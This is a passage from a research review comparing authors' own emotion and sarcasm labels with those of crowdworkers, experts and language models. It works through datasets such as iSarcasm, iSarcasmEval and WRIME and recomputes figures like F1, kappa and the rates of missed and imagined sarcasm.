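The new posts also differed from the real ones. They were 51 percent longer than recent posts and 26 percent longer than posts people had searched for. They described events that were more intense and more typical of the emotion. Memes and comments on a specific news item, both common on social media, were scarce or absent. The label also means something slightly different here, because the researchers choose it and the author writes a text to match. It records the instruction the author tried to follow, and nobody labels the finished text.

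Even so, Bagdon and colleagues found the new posts useful for training. A text classifier trained on them reached an F1 score of 0.42 on real posts, compared with 0.41 for one trained on real posts. But the classifier trained on new posts scored 0.58 on other new posts. Language models trained on neither set showed a similar gap, which suggests that texts written to order are easier to classify. Bagdon and colleagues recommend training on such texts and testing on real ones. The models are old by now, but a developer who tests a newer system only on texts written to order still risks overrating it.

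### Questions at the moment of writing

Someone who labels an old post has to remember what they meant or felt, and may have changed their mind since. Psychologists who study mood reduce this problem by asking people for reports as they go about their day. Ma and colleagues applied the same idea in their chatbot, which recommends products.

When a user sent a message, the system first checked that it wasn't spam or a greeting. A small language model then judged whether the message was relevant to something the company wanted to know, such as the user's mood or how soon they might buy something. If it was, the system showed the user a pop-up with four questions, each answerable with one click or one word. Users had to wait five seconds before answering, to give them time to read, and the company paid them for each answer. In October and November 2025, the system showed 54,977 of these pop-ups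 and collected 185,548 answers, about 84 percent of the maximum.

To compare authors with outsiders, Ma and colleagues took 1,962 questions about emotion, six from each of 327 users. All the users had answered at least ten questions before, so they were people who did not mind the pop-ups or who wanted the money. For each question, a language model had written four options to suit the conversation, such as "Concerned about pollution" instead of "Concerned". The outsiders were three language models, 196 Mechanical Turk workers, and 30 people the researchers call experts, whom they found by referral and instructed individually. The outsiders saw up to five recent messages before guessing the user's choice. The experts answered a sample of 300 questions. Every question received three answers from each group that saw it.

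| | Matched the author | Kappa within the group | Time per answer | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 42.8% | 0.36 | not given | not given |
| Experts | 42.3% | 0.12 | 34 seconds | 19 cents |
| Crowdworkers | 33.2% | 0.07 | 18 seconds | 17 cents |
| Authors | | | 10 seconds | 8 cents |

Ma and colleagues swap the language models' and the experts' match rates in their text. The rates in their table must be right, because the text gives the experts 42.76 percent, and no whole number of correct answers out of their 900 produces that figure. The crowdworkers did badly partly because they hurried. At their average speed, they had time to read about 50 words per conversation, less than half the length of a typical one.

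All three groups beat the 25 percent expected from guessing but still disagreed with the author more than half the time. This doesn't show that outsiders usually misjudge how people feel, because the model that wrote the options had to offer four emotions that were all plausible for the message. The message was less help in choosing between them when the model did this well. A question about whether the user was pleased or annoyed might have produced far more matches. The design also limits the authors. The system always included its own guess among the options, and if a user's real feeling was not on the list, the "author label" is only the closest option a model generated.

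Ma and colleagues recognize that matching the author means little if authors click at random. To test whether they do, they gave language models five questions that a user had seen, with answers from either that user or outsiders, and had the models predict the user's reply to a new question. The largest of the three models was right 46.9 percent of the time with the user's own answers, 43.6 percent with the experts', 42.7 percent with the language models' and 40.8 percent with the crowdworkers'. The user's answers also helped the two smaller models most, by 1.5 and 4.7 points over the next best source.

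The users' answers therefore contain some information about the users themselves. But consistent answers do well on the test even if they are false. A user who always picks the most cheerful option is easy to predict from past answers, and using the experts' more accurate labels for that person would make the prediction worse. People can also be wrong about their own feelings, even when they report them quickly.

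The cost advantage of author labels over crowdworker labels depends on what the researchers chose to pay. They offered crowdworkers 5 dollars for 30 questions because they expected the work to take half an hour, but it took nine minutes. At the planned rate of 10 dollars an hour, each answer would have cost about 5 cents, less than an author's. However, projects commonly pay several outsiders to label the same text, which multiplies the cost, and a text usually has only one author.

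Ma and colleagues also offer evidence from advertising. They used author labels to train a system that recommends products during a chat, and users clicked on 7.5 percent of its advertisements. They clicked on 1.4 percent of an established advertising company's banners, which ran alongside for eight days. The paper calls this a 537 percent improvement, but 7.5 is about 5.4 times 1.4, an improvement of about 440 percent. The lead authors' company sells the labeling service and profits from such a result. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the labels, because the chatbot's advertisements were written to fit the conversation and the banners were not. Even if better labels did produce the extra clicks, a click shows that a person found an advertisement interesting, not that they had answered truthfully about how they felt.

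## How often do outside readers miss or imagine sarcasm?

Outside readers can miss sarcasm, by taking a sarcastic text as sincere, or imagine it where the author intended none. The two main English tests of this compared outsiders' labels with the authors' own. A majority of outsiders missed the sarcasm in 30 percent of the sarcastic texts in one test and 20 percent in the other. In both tests, a majority imagined sarcasm in about one in seven of the texts that weren't sarcastic.

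### Three annotators per tweet

The iSarcasm dataset, in which Twitter users labeled their own tweets, contains 777 sarcastic tweets and 3,707 others. None of them carries "#sarcasm" or a similar tag, so a search for tags would have missed all 777 sarcastic tweets.

Oprea and Magdy paid three people to label each tweet in a test sample and kept the majority's answer. All the annotators had the same gender and came from the same country, because earlier research had linked both to how people understand sarcasm. That should help annotators agree with one another, but it does nothing to bring them closer to authors of a different gender or country. The comparison covers 459 tweets:

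| | Author: sarcastic | Author: not sarcastic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority: sarcastic | 61 | 50 | 111 |
| Majority: not sarcastic | 26 | 322 | 348 |
| Total | 87 | 372 | 459 |

With the author labels as ground truth, the annotators' scores are:

precision = 61 / 111 = 0.55

recall = 61 / 87 = 0.70

F1 = 2 × 0.55 × 0.70 / (0.55 + 0.70) = 0.616

The majority label matched the author's on 383 of the 459 tweets, or 83 percent. Two people labeling at random at these rates would match on 66 percent of them, so kappa is (0.834 − 0.660) / (1 − 0.660) = 0.51.

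Oprea and Magdy point out that the annotators missed 30 percent of the sarcastic tweets, and that 45 percent of the 111 tweets they called sarcastic were not. They conclude that "third-party annotation for sarcasm should not be trusted". That is fair for a project that needs to know what a particular author meant, such as one collecting examples of intended sarcasm. But the labels are still informative. A tweet in this sample has a 19 percent chance of being sarcastic. The chance rises to 55 percent if the majority of annotators call it sarcastic, and falls to 7 percent if the majority do not.

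The annotators' majority vote also agreed with the authors more than the annotators agreed with one another, with a pairwise kappa of only 0.36 to 0.39. Voting explains some of the difference because it cancels individual mistakes, though not errors that most readers share. For the older Riloff tweets, the annotators agreed with one another more than their majority agreed with the authors, but they had read the tweets without the tags that marked the sarcasm.

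The figure of 45 percent depends on how common sarcasm is in the sample, which the survey largely determined. The annotators imagined sarcasm in 13 percent of the non-sarcastic tweets. If their rates of missed and imagined sarcasm stayed the same in a sample where half the tweets were sarcastic, 16 percent of the tweets they flagged as sarcastic would be mistakes. If one tweet in ten were sarcastic, 63 percent would be. A project can therefore rely less on outsiders to find sarcasm when it is rare.

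Some of the disagreement may be about what counts as sarcastic, not what the author meant. A linguist sorted the 777 tweets using a narrow definition, in which sarcasm contradicts the facts and criticizes an addressee, and only 324 fit. The linguist classed 245 as irony without obvious criticism of an addressee, and the rest as satire, overstatement, understatement or rhetorical questions. An annotator could understand a joke and still not call it sarcasm. For example, one user tweeted that the worst part of giving up cigarettes was running into old schoolmates at a vape shop, and called this sarcastic because many things about quitting are harder.

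Sarcasm-detection programs of the time did much worse than the annotators. The best of the seven that Oprea and Magdy tested had an F1 score of 0.364, although such programs had scored as high as 0.874 on older datasets. A program that called every tweet sarcastic would have scored about 0.3.

### Five annotators per text

For a larger test, Abu Farha, Oprea and colleagues released the iSarcasmEval dataset in *SemEval-2022 Task 6* (2022) and invited research teams to build programs for it. Its English test set has 200 sarcastic texts and 1,200 others. The recruitment site had restricted the collection of its members' tweets, so people wrote new texts on request.

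The source of the non-sarcastic texts is less clear. The organizers describe their approach as similar to the one they used for Arabic, where they took the non-sarcastic texts from tweets that outside annotators had unanimously called not sarcastic. If they did the same in English, any count of imagined sarcasm compares one group of outsiders with another. But they also describe the whole dataset as labeled by its authors.

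To find out how well people do on these texts, Abu Farha, Wilson and colleagues (2022), in *Sarcasm Detection is Way Too Easy!*, collected labels from five native speakers for each one. Only people who answered every question correctly on a test with clear examples could take part. The researchers compared them with the program that had won the competition:

| | Missed, of 200 sarcastic texts | Imagined, in 1,200 others | F1 |
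|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of five people | 39 | 164 | 0.613 |
| Winning program | 72 | 95 | 0.605 |
| Individual people | not given | not given | 0.523 |

The majority's results are close to those from iSarcasm. Kappa with the reference labels, calculated from these counts, is 0.53, compared with 0.51 before. The majority again imagined sarcasm in just under 14 percent of the non-sarcastic texts. It missed a smaller share of the sarcastic ones, perhaps because five votes are more reliable than three, or because sarcasm is plainer in texts written to order than in old tweets.

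A single annotator did worse than the winning program, but the majority vote of five did slightly better. The program flagged fewer texts, so it missed more sarcasm but wrongly flagged fewer texts as sarcastic. Together, the majority's and the program's labels could sort the texts fairly well. Of the 167 texts that both flagged, 119 were sarcastic, compared with 30 of the 1,019 that neither flagged.

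In a few cases, the sarcasm that outside readers seemed to imagine may be real. In one text, the writer reported losing a follower after saying they were unwell, and ended with "Dontcha love Twitter". The author labeled the text "not sarcastic", but the majority of annotators and the program labeled it sarcastic, and Abu Farha and colleagues suspect that the author's label was wrong. Alternatively, the author may have been labeling the text as a whole, most of which is a plain report.

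On Arabic texts, the majority vote of five people reached an F1 score of 0.665, and the best program reached 0.563. The people missed 50 of 200 sarcastic texts and the program missed 24, but the program labelled non-sarcastic texts as sarcastic much more often. Dialect was one reason for the people's misses, since even a native speaker may not know an author's dialect. Of the 21 sarcastic texts with dialect-specific words, the people missed eight and the program missed one. The program was trained on a billion tweets, which probably covered more dialects than the annotators knew.

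### Choosing between a sarcastic text and its sincere version

The people who wrote the sarcastic texts also rewrote them to say the same thing sincerely. In another part of the test, the annotators saw both versions and were asked to pick the sarcastic one. A majority chose correctly in 194 of 200 pairs, or 97 percent. Individual annotators were right 82 percent of the time, and the winning program was right 87 percent of the time.

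Much of the improvement comes from the format. The annotators knew that exactly one text in each pair was sarcastic, so they didn't have to decide how suspicious a remark must look before they called it sarcasm. If the majority had flagged texts at its earlier rates, 80.5 percent for sarcastic texts and 13.7 percent for others, and guessed at random when it flagged both or neither, it would still have picked the right one 83 percent of the time.

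The rest of the improvement probably comes from what the sincere version reveals. Someone who reads only "Wow the weather is practically tropical" can't tell whether the author is enjoying a hot day or complaining about a cold one. The sincere version, "The weather outside is freezing today", makes clear that the day is cold. Annotators who see both texts then need only notice which one expresses the author's belief indirectly. The 97 percent therefore shows that people recognize sarcasm very well once they know the author's real opinion, but not that they can work out that opinion for themselves, as an annotator with a single text must.

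The pairs that were still difficult support the same conclusion. One author sarcastically asked whether the footballer Mohamed Salah "isnt a bad player", and gave a sincere version saying he is one of the best in the world. A reader who knows nothing about football could mistake the sincere version for sarcastic exaggeration.

Abu Farha and colleagues also sorted the 200 sarcastic texts by what made them easy or hard. The words clashed with the implied feeling in 42 texts, as in "I love being ignored", and the majority missed the sarcasm in only one of these. It missed 14 of the 50 texts that required knowledge about the speaker and 13 of the 31 that required knowledge about the world, which together account for 69 percent of the 39 misses. For example, the majority missed the sarcasm in "Really happy that the weather has stayed like this for the whole weekend", which depends on what the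 weather had been like. However, the researchers drew up the categories after looking at the errors, so they may have been more inclined to describe a text as needing context because many people had misread it.

### Does more context help?

If missing context causes most of the misses, annotators should do better when they have more of it. Abercrombie and Hovy (2016), in *Putting Sarcasm Detection into Context*, tested this with 300 replies on Twitter and 60 volunteers. Two volunteers judged each reply. Depending on the reply, they saw one of the following:

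- the reply alone
- the reply and its author's profile
- the reply and the profile of the person it answered
- the reply and the tweet it answered
- all of these together

The volunteers agreed most when they saw the reply alone. They gave the same answer 70 percent of the time, and Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does, was 0.35. Alpha fell to 0.18 when they had all the information and was negative when they had one kind of extra information.

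Volunteers were most accurate when they saw the reply and the tweet before it, scoring 0.80 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They were least accurate when they saw everything, including profiles. The preceding tweet therefore improved accuracy, even though it lowered agreement. One possible reason is that two people who see only the reply react to the same wording, and so agree even where it misleads them both. Profiles may have lowered accuracy by giving volunteers more to read that had little to do with the remark.

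The experiment is too small to prove any of this. Each of the five conditions had about 60 replies, and since a fifth of the replies in the collection were sarcastic, each would have had only about 12 sarcastic ones. The conditions also used different replies, so one group may have been harder to judge. The correct answers came from Abercrombie and Hovy, who had read the conversations, the profiles and the users' earlier tweets, and not from the people who wrote the tweets. The experiment therefore tested whether volunteers could match better-informed outsiders. Abercrombie and Hovy acknowledge the problem and conclude that the best labels would come from people who share the background knowledge of the conversation.

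The background that readers share with a writer can also include culture. Oprea and Magdy describe a study in which Indian linguists relabeled the Riloff tweets, which Americans had labeled first. Indians and Americans disagreed with each other more than annotators of the same nationality did. Despite their training, the Indian linguists, who were culturally further from the tweets' writers, also disagreed among themselves more than the Americans did.

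### Annoyance as a clue

The Conversational Sarcasm Corpus gives observers the situation as well as the remark, and includes ratings from both the speaker and the observers. Jang and Frassinelli (2024), in *Generalizable Sarcasm Detection Is Just Around The Corner, Of Course!*, describe how they built it:

1. They wrote 72 everyday situations involving a friend or colleague called Steve, who often behaves in a silly or annoying way. In one, he gives you a watering can for your birthday although you don't own a plant.
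2. They asked 188 people to imagine themselves in either 32 or 40 of these situations and type what they would say. One answer to the watering can was "Maybe I will use it as an outside shower."
3. After a person had answered every situation, they rated how sarcastic each of their own answers was, from 1 ("not at all") to 6 ("completely"). Because the question came last, it could not prompt anyone to be sarcastic.
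4. Between four and six observers read the same situations and answers and rated them on the same scale.

If a rating above the midpoint counts as sarcastic, 31 percent of the 7,040 answers were sarcastic by the speakers' own ratings and 34 percent by the observers' average rating. The observers agreed only moderately about which answers were more sarcastic. Their agreement, measured by Kendall's W on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.46 in the first round of collection and 0.56 in the second. Some answers were very short. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025), a competition in which programs predict how each observer rated an answer, gives an example in which Steve says "hi!" and the speaker answers "hi". Two observers rated this answer 1, one rated it 2 and one rated it 3.

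The speakers and observers also rated how annoyed the speaker felt. In *The Difficult Case of Intended and Perceived Sarcasm*, Jang and Frassinelli (2025) used these ratings to study when speakers and observers disagree about sarcasm. They called an answer congruous if the speaker was both annoyed and sarcastic or neither, and incongruous if the speaker was only one of the two. Observers' sarcasm ratings were closer to the speaker's for congruous answers. Among these answers, the ratings were closer still when observers correctly judged the speaker's annoyance, but judging it correctly did not help with incongruous answers.

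This suggests that observers infer sarcasm partly from how irritated they think the speaker must be. In one situation, Steve has spent half a year in Japan and now comments at every meal on how people eat there. One speaker answered, "That's cool to hear!" and reported no annoyance and no sarcasm. An observer, who presumably found Steve tiresome, gave both the highest rating. Another observer made the opposite error when Steve asked about a date and the speaker replied, "We're going for Malaysian and then a gig." The speaker felt hardly any annoyance but rated the reply as completely sarcastic, while the observer saw no sarcasm in it.

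It is hard to see any sarcasm in the reply about the date, even after learning how the speaker rated it. The speaker may have had a joke in mind that the words don't convey, or may have misread the scale. Careless ratings are a problem for the whole analysis. A speaker who clicks at random will often give ratings for annoyance and sarcasm that don't match, and will also disagree with the observers. That would produce a link between mismatched ratings and disagreement even if observers paid no attention to annoyance. Careless clicking probably doesn't explain the whole result, but Jang and Frassinelli's analysis cannot separate it from sarcasm that observers missed.

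The situations also limit what the corpus can show. Steve, the addressee, doesn't exist, so nobody could ask him whether he understood. Observers read only a few sentences about him, so they lack the knowledge that real friends have of each other's habits.

### Whose labels do language models match?

Jang and Frassinelli found that some language models matched the observers' labels better and others the speakers'. In their 2024 experiments, they trained small models such as BERT, which classify texts but do not write them, on either observers' or speakers' labels and tested them on labels of the same kind. When BERT saw both the situation and the answer, its F1 score was 0.73 for observers' labels and 0.68 for speakers'. The other two models also scored higher on observers' labels. Removing the situation lowered the scores by only 0.01 to 0.03. The situation may still matter, because Jang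 and Frassinelli simply joined it to the answer, and the models may have made little use of it.

The 2025 experiments added four chatbot-style models from the Llama and Qwen families, which were asked a question about each answer but had not been trained on the corpus. On congruous answers, these models matched the speakers' labels better than the observers'. One Qwen model, for example, scored 0.64 against speakers' labels and 0.59 against observers'. On incongruous answers, this difference largely disappeared.

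Jang and Frassinelli suggest that models like BERT act as observers, while models that generate text tend to take the speaker's point of view. They told two of the generative models to answer as an outside observer would, but the models' scores against observers' labels did not improve, and their explanations still focused on what the speaker was feeling.

There are simpler explanations. The observers' label averages several people's ratings, while the speaker's label is one person's rating and so contains more random error. A model trained on the averages has a more consistent pattern to learn, which would explain BERT's results without reference to point of view. The generative models had no such training. They scored lower against observers' labels than against speakers' labels mainly where the observers disagreed, and there the average may fall on either side of the midpoint almost by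 chance. Where observers agreed, one of the larger models scored 0.71 against observers' labels and 0.70 against speakers' labels. Where they disagreed, it scored 0.53 and 0.58.

The selection of congruous answers may also favor the speaker. An answer counts as congruous only if the speaker's two ratings match, which removes many of the speaker's careless ratings but doesn't filter out careless ratings by observers. To test whether a model's design matters, researchers would have to train both kinds of model on the same labels and compare the speaker with a single observer instead of an average.

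Telling the models how annoyed the speaker had been gave mixed results. When scored against speakers' labels on incongruous answers, BERT and a similar model improved by 0.05 and 0.06. Among the generative models, one Qwen model's score on the same answers rose by 0.14, while the largest Llama model's fell by 0.07.

### Newer models

The generative models in these experiments had at most 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and were much weaker than the best models of their time. But *SarcasmBench* (2024) found that large language models still trailed smaller models trained to detect sarcasm, though GPT-4 was clearly ahead of the other large models.

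In *Decision Biases and Intent-Irony Decoupling in Large Language Models*, Guo, Sun and Guan (2026) compared ten later models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 300 people on short stories in Chinese. Newer versions have since replaced all of these models. In one story, Amy and Cathy sing in an opera, and afterward Amy says to Cathy, "Tonight we gave a superb performance." The researchers kept this sentence the same but varied how the performance had gone, from excellent to disastrous.

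People correctly judged whether the remark was ironic 74.6 percent of the time, and the models 68.9 percent. The models distinguished ironic remarks from sincere ones at least as well as people did, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so considerably better, but all the models called remarks ironic too readily. The measures that Guo and colleagues report imply that people recognized about 87 percent of the ironic remarks and imagined irony in 38 percent of the others, while Gemini recognized about 99 percent but imagined irony in more than 60 percent. When Amy had sung well and only Cathy had gone off key, the models already rated the remark as almost certainly ironic, whereas people's ratings rose gradually as the performance got worse.

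The models also did poorly on lies. In one version, Amy says the same sentence to a strict director because she doesn't want to be blamed for the bad performance. Someone who wants to be believed is not being ironic. The models detected even more clearly than people did that Amy wanted the director to believe her, but they lowered their irony ratings much less. An annotation project that used such a model would therefore get labels that lean heavily toward irony wherever the words clash with the facts.

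In these stories, relevant context strongly affected whether people read a sentence as ironic. On a scale from 0 to 1, people's average irony rating for the same sentence rose from 0.09 after an excellent performance to 0.85 after a disaster. The stories state exactly what happened and who knew about it, which a Twitter profile rarely does. But Amy is a fictional character, and the researchers decided which of her remarks were ironic, so the study doesn't measure whether people or models can recover a real author's intention.

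Good results on invented texts may not carry over to real ones. Mahato, Mishra and Ghosh (2026), in *LLMs in Sarcasm Detection?*, found that language models were almost perfect on computer-generated examples of sarcasm but did no better than guessing on real human speech. They attribute this to statistical patterns in generated text that let a model find the answer without understanding the remark. Scoring a current model against the author labels in iSarcasmEval would test more directly whether it recovers what writers meant. However, those labels have been public since 2022, so a new model may have seen them in training. A fair test would need new texts from authors who have kept their labels private.

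## How well do outside readers recover an author's emotions?

Outside readers usually do better than chance at naming an author's emotions, but they miss many and agree with one another more than with the author. Psychologists call the ability to infer another person's thoughts and feelings empathic accuracy. According to *Empathy Detection from Text, Audiovisual, Audio or Physiological Signals*, they often measure it by comparing one person's guesses with the other person's own report. Annotation researchers have run similar tests on social media posts, customer-service chats and recorded speech, and the results depend heavily on the emotion and on how much the text reveals.

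### Twenty-eight labels to choose from

Li and colleagues asked 123 social media users in the United States to upload posts they had written in the past year and to select every emotion they believed each post expressed. The list had 27 emotions plus "neutral". Six people then labeled each of the 729 posts from the same list. Three of them shared the author's age group, gender and race, and three differed from the author in at least two of these. Five language models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, labeled the posts too. The researchers took a majority vote within each group and scored it against the author's labels:

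| Majority vote | Precision | Recall | Macro F1 | Macro F1 with seven broad groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three similar annotators | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| Three dissimilar annotators | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| Five language models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.54 |

Macro F1 is the plain average of 28 F1 scores, one for each label, so a rare emotion such as grief counts as much as joy. A score of 0.32 therefore doesn't mean that annotators were right about 32 percent of the posts. Macro F1 also gives no credit for near misses. If an author selects joy and excitement and an annotator selects joy and pride, the annotator gets one hit, one miss and one false alarm, even though they understood the post in much the same way. Authors selected two or more emotions for over half of the posts, so near misses had many chances to occur.

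Li and colleagues merged the 28 labels into seven broad groups to see how much confusion between similar emotions mattered. The scores rose, but human annotators still found only about 40 percent of the emotions that authors had reported, so such confusion explains only part of the gap. Some of the rise must also be due to luck, because a guess is more likely to be right when there are fewer options.

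Majority voting probably lowered the human scores. An emotion needed two of three votes to count, and with 28 labels, two people can easily give the same impression different names. For at least half of the posts, the dissimilar annotators' vote had no emotion in common with the author's labels. When Li and colleagues scored annotators individually, those similar to the author in age group, gender and race had an average F1 of 0.30 and the dissimilar ones 0.28, so similarity helped very little.

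The models identified more of the authors' emotions because they selected more labels, and they marked almost no posts as neutral. Giving them the author's age, gender and race made little difference. These models are now several generations old, so their score of 0.40 is not a limit on what current software can do.

The author labels are also open to question. Li and colleagues judged that 9.2 percent of them could not reasonably be justified by the post. They kept these labels because nobody else can check what an author felt. However, they had asked authors what the post expressed, and a person can feel an emotion without expressing it. One author wrote "Introducing Toki!:) He's a ringneck dove." and labeled it with love, excitement and optimism. A reader might guess the first two, but nothing in the post suggests optimism.

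### Strong feelings that readers don't see

Intensity ratings, unlike a list of labels, can show whether readers misjudge how strong an emotion is. In *WRIME*, Kajiwara, Chu and colleagues (2021) had 50 Japanese writers rate a total of 17,000 of their own past posts for eight emotions, from 0 (none) to 3 (strong). Three readers each rated all of these posts. The writers reported at least a weak emotion in 30 percent of their ratings, while the readers did so in only 17 to 24 percent of theirs.

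| Emotion | Readers' ratings of "none" when the writer reported a strong emotion | Kappa, writer and reader | Kappa, two readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joy | 18% | 0.62–0.63 | 0.66–0.70 |
| Sadness | 34% | 0.45–0.53 | 0.55–0.61 |
| Surprise | 36% | 0.34–0.40 | 0.34–0.44 |
| Anger | 59% | 0.36–0.39 | 0.58–0.63 |
| Trust | 82% | 0.09–0.15 | 0.20–0.30 |

The kappa in this table is a weighted version, which penalizes large differences between two ratings more than small ones.

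Writers and readers agreed to a similar degree about surprise and anger, but for different reasons. Readers disagreed with one another about surprise almost as much as they disagreed with the writer, so surprise may be hard to judge from a short post. They largely agreed with one another about anger but missed most of the anger that writers reported. For example, one person wrote that their car had a flat tire and that they had heard it might be mischief. The writer reported strong sadness and anger. All three readers noticed the sadness, but two saw no anger and the third saw only a little.

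This may be partly because Kajiwara and colleagues told the readers to rate the emotions they received from the post, not to guess what the writer had felt. A reader might realize that the car's owner was probably furious and still receive mostly sadness from such a flat report. There were also only three readers, all women in their thirties and forties, so the exact percentages may not hold for other readers.

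### Thanks without gratitude

Outsiders can also report emotions that the author does not. For *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz*, Labat, Demeester and Hoste (2025) had 179 people play customers in chats with what they thought was a customer-service chatbot but was actually a student typing the replies. Each participant had 12 chats in about an hour and a half, then labeled their own messages from the first chat. Three outside annotators labeled the same messages.

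The outsiders agreed with one another fairly well (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.61), but their average agreement with the participants was only 0.21. The difference was clearest for gratitude, on which the outsiders agreed almost perfectly (kappa of 0.96). Yet in 56 percent of the cases where the outsider or the participant had marked gratitude, only the outsider had. For desire, the figure was 91 percent.

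Labat and colleagues suggest that the outsiders relied on explicit words such as "thank you" and "want". A customer who types "thanks" before closing a chat has thanked someone, whether or not they feel grateful. The messages therefore probably did express thanks, as the outsiders judged, though the participants may have been right to report feeling nothing in particular. Similarly, a customer who wants a refund may regard the request as neutral, and psychologists generally class desire as a motivational state rather than a basic emotion.

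The reverse happened with fear, relief and admiration. In more than 70 percent of cases, only the participant had marked the emotion. When participants reported relief, outsiders often chose gratitude. Outsiders rarely used the relief and admiration labels, so those two results are based on few messages.

A staged chat probably exaggerates the gap. The participants were acting out problems the researchers had invented, so they had less reason to feel anything than a customer with a real complaint. Unlike the outsiders, they also had not been trained to use the labels.

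### Valence and activation

Some researchers rate emotions on scales instead of naming them. Valence runs from negative to positive, and activation, also called arousal, runs from calm to excited. Rage and terror are both negative and highly activated, while contentment is positive and calm. El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026), in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, trained models on observers' ratings of podcast clips on these scales, then tested how well the models predicted other speakers' ratings of their own emotions. They measured agreement with the concordance correlation coefficient, which is 1 when two sets of ratings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated.

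One test used 273 monologues of about two minutes each, which the speakers had rated immediately after talking. The best models scored 0.64 for valence and 0.48 for activation against observers' ratings. Against the speakers' own ratings, models trained only on the podcasts scored between 0.26 and 0.32 for valence and no more than 0.08 for activation. Observers' averaged ratings also matched the speakers' poorly, scoring 0.35 for valence and -0.18 for activation. The models had learned to predict observers' ratings, which did not reflect how activated the speakers felt.

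Activation was much easier to predict in a second collection, of acted conversations, where the best model scored 0.53 for activation and 0.42 for valence against the speakers' self-reports. These speakers had rated themselves after watching their own recordings, which El-Tawil and colleagues think brought their ratings closer to the observers'. A person who watches and hears themselves is partly judging from the outside. The way a project collects author labels can therefore be enough to bring them closer to outside labels.

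El-Tawil and colleagues also had a language model score how personally significant each text was to the speaker, from 1 to 5. The same model predicted the speaker's valence with a coefficient of 0.8 for monologues with the top score, but the models' results were near zero for those with the lowest two scores. People may show their feelings more openly when a subject matters to them, which would make those feelings easier to recognize.

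That explanation is plausible but unproven, because nobody asked the speakers what mattered to them. The model may have given high scores to texts with obvious emotional content, which any reader would find easier to judge. People also tend to describe important events as very good or very bad, and extremes are easier to tell apart than mild feelings. El-Tawil and colleagues found almost no correlation between significance and valence in the monologues, but the correlation would also be close to zero if significant monologues clustered at both ends of the valence scale.

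### What a reader needs to know about the event

Even a reader who knows what happened can get the writer's emotion wrong. According to appraisal theory, emotions arise from a person's evaluations of an event, called *appraisals*, such as how pleasant it was, who was responsible and how much control they had. The same event can therefore make one person sad and another proud. *Where are We in Event-centric Emotion Analysis?* (2023) gives the example of someone who wrote "I put together a funeral service for my Aunt". Most readers thought the writer was sad and had little control over the situation, but the writer had felt proud and in control. Because of such cases, *Emotion-Aware, Emotion-Agnostic, or Automatic* (2021) concludes that labels for appraisals and emotions should ideally come from the person who had the experience.

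Bagdon, Silberer and Klinger (2026), in *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception*, tested how much understanding the event behind a post helps readers recover its author's emotion. They collected 7,200 posts with text and a picture from 1,101 authors. Each author described the event, rated 21 appraisals of it, and chose from six emotions to label both what they had felt and what the post expressed. Three readers tried to reconstruct these answers for each of 1,440 posts. Individual readers had an average F1 of 0.47 against the authors' labels for what the post expressed and 0.57 against one another. They did best on sadness (0.60) and joy (0.58) and worst on disgust (0.38) and surprise (0.35). A majority vote raised the average against the authors' labels only to 0.48.

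Bagdon and colleagues sorted the readers' answers by how closely the reader's description of the event resembled the author's. F1 rose from 0.34 in the least similar quarter to 0.61 in the most similar. This doesn't prove that understanding the event helped, since a plainly written post makes both the event and the emotion easier to recognize. But another experiment also suggests that it did. A small model scored 0.51 when it learned from the posts and 0.60 when the researchers replaced each post with the author's description of the event, from which they had removed the name of the target emotion.

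Readers did much worse when authors expressed something other than what they had felt. The main emotion felt and the main emotion expressed differed in about 10 percent of posts, and readers' F1 was 0.25 lower on these than on the full set. Readers had to name the emotion the author meant to express, so hidden feelings alone do not explain the lower score. Perhaps traces of the felt emotion remained in the post and misled them.

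Readers were poor at judging most appraisals. Even averaging three readers' ratings came only about as close to the author's rating as guessing the dataset's average every time. Pleasantness was one of the exceptions. *Understanding Annotator Perception* (Yeo and Jaidka, 2025) reports a similar pattern in 1,400 reviews of purchases. Readers' ratings matched the writers' best for pleasantness, fairness and whether the purchase had served the writer's goals, and worst for how far the writer held circumstances responsible. It seems that readers can often tell whether an experience was good or bad, but have more trouble telling what the writer thought made it so.

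Explicit wording also helps outsiders recover an author's emotions. In Li and colleagues' study, the posts that outsiders labeled almost perfectly contained words such as "happy" or "thank you", while many of the worst mismatches were Reddit comments shown without the surrounding conversation. But in the customer-service chats, explicit words can increase outsiders' agreement with one another more than their agreement with the author.

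We can't tell from these studies how well the strongest current models would do, because Bagdon and colleagues and El-Tawil and colleagues tested only small ones. A stronger model may detect clues that these models and human readers miss, but a short post may not contain the clues it would need.

### Are outside labels better because they are easier to learn?

Someone could accept all of these results and still prefer outside labels, because they may be less noisy than author labels. Outside annotators agree with one another more than with the author, and outside labels are often easier for models to predict.

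Agreement among outside readers is weak evidence that they have recovered the author's emotions. *GoodNewsEveryone* (2019) cites work by Buechel and Hahn as showing that annotators agree more about the reader's emotion than about the writer's, although Buechel and Hahn's experiment on film reviews had the opposite result. Outsiders gave both kinds of rating. For the "author" ratings in their dataset *EmoBank* (2017), crowdworkers used a list of linguistic hints, which could have made them agree more without making their ratings closer to what the author felt.

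The evidence about prediction is stronger. Kajiwara and colleagues trained the language model BERT on either the writers' or the readers' ratings and tested it on both. The scores are weighted kappas:

| | Tested on writers' ratings | Tested on readers' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on writers' ratings | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| Trained on readers' ratings | 0.24 | 0.44 |

The comparison between 0.14 and 0.44 is unfair to the writers. The same three readers rated every post, so the model could learn how they used the scale, but it could not learn the habits of the writers in the test set because none of them appeared in the training set. Averaging the three readers' ratings also removed some random error.

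However, this advantage does not explain why the model trained on readers' ratings was better at predicting the *writers'* ratings, with 0.24 against 0.14. This result suggests that outside labels can be useful training data even when the goal is to learn what writers felt. Each writer's ratings reflect both the post's meaning and how that writer uses the scale, and a model may learn more from the steadier average of three readers. Giving the model trained on writers' ratings the writers' personality test scores raised its 0.14 to 0.18, so differences between writers did seem to matter.

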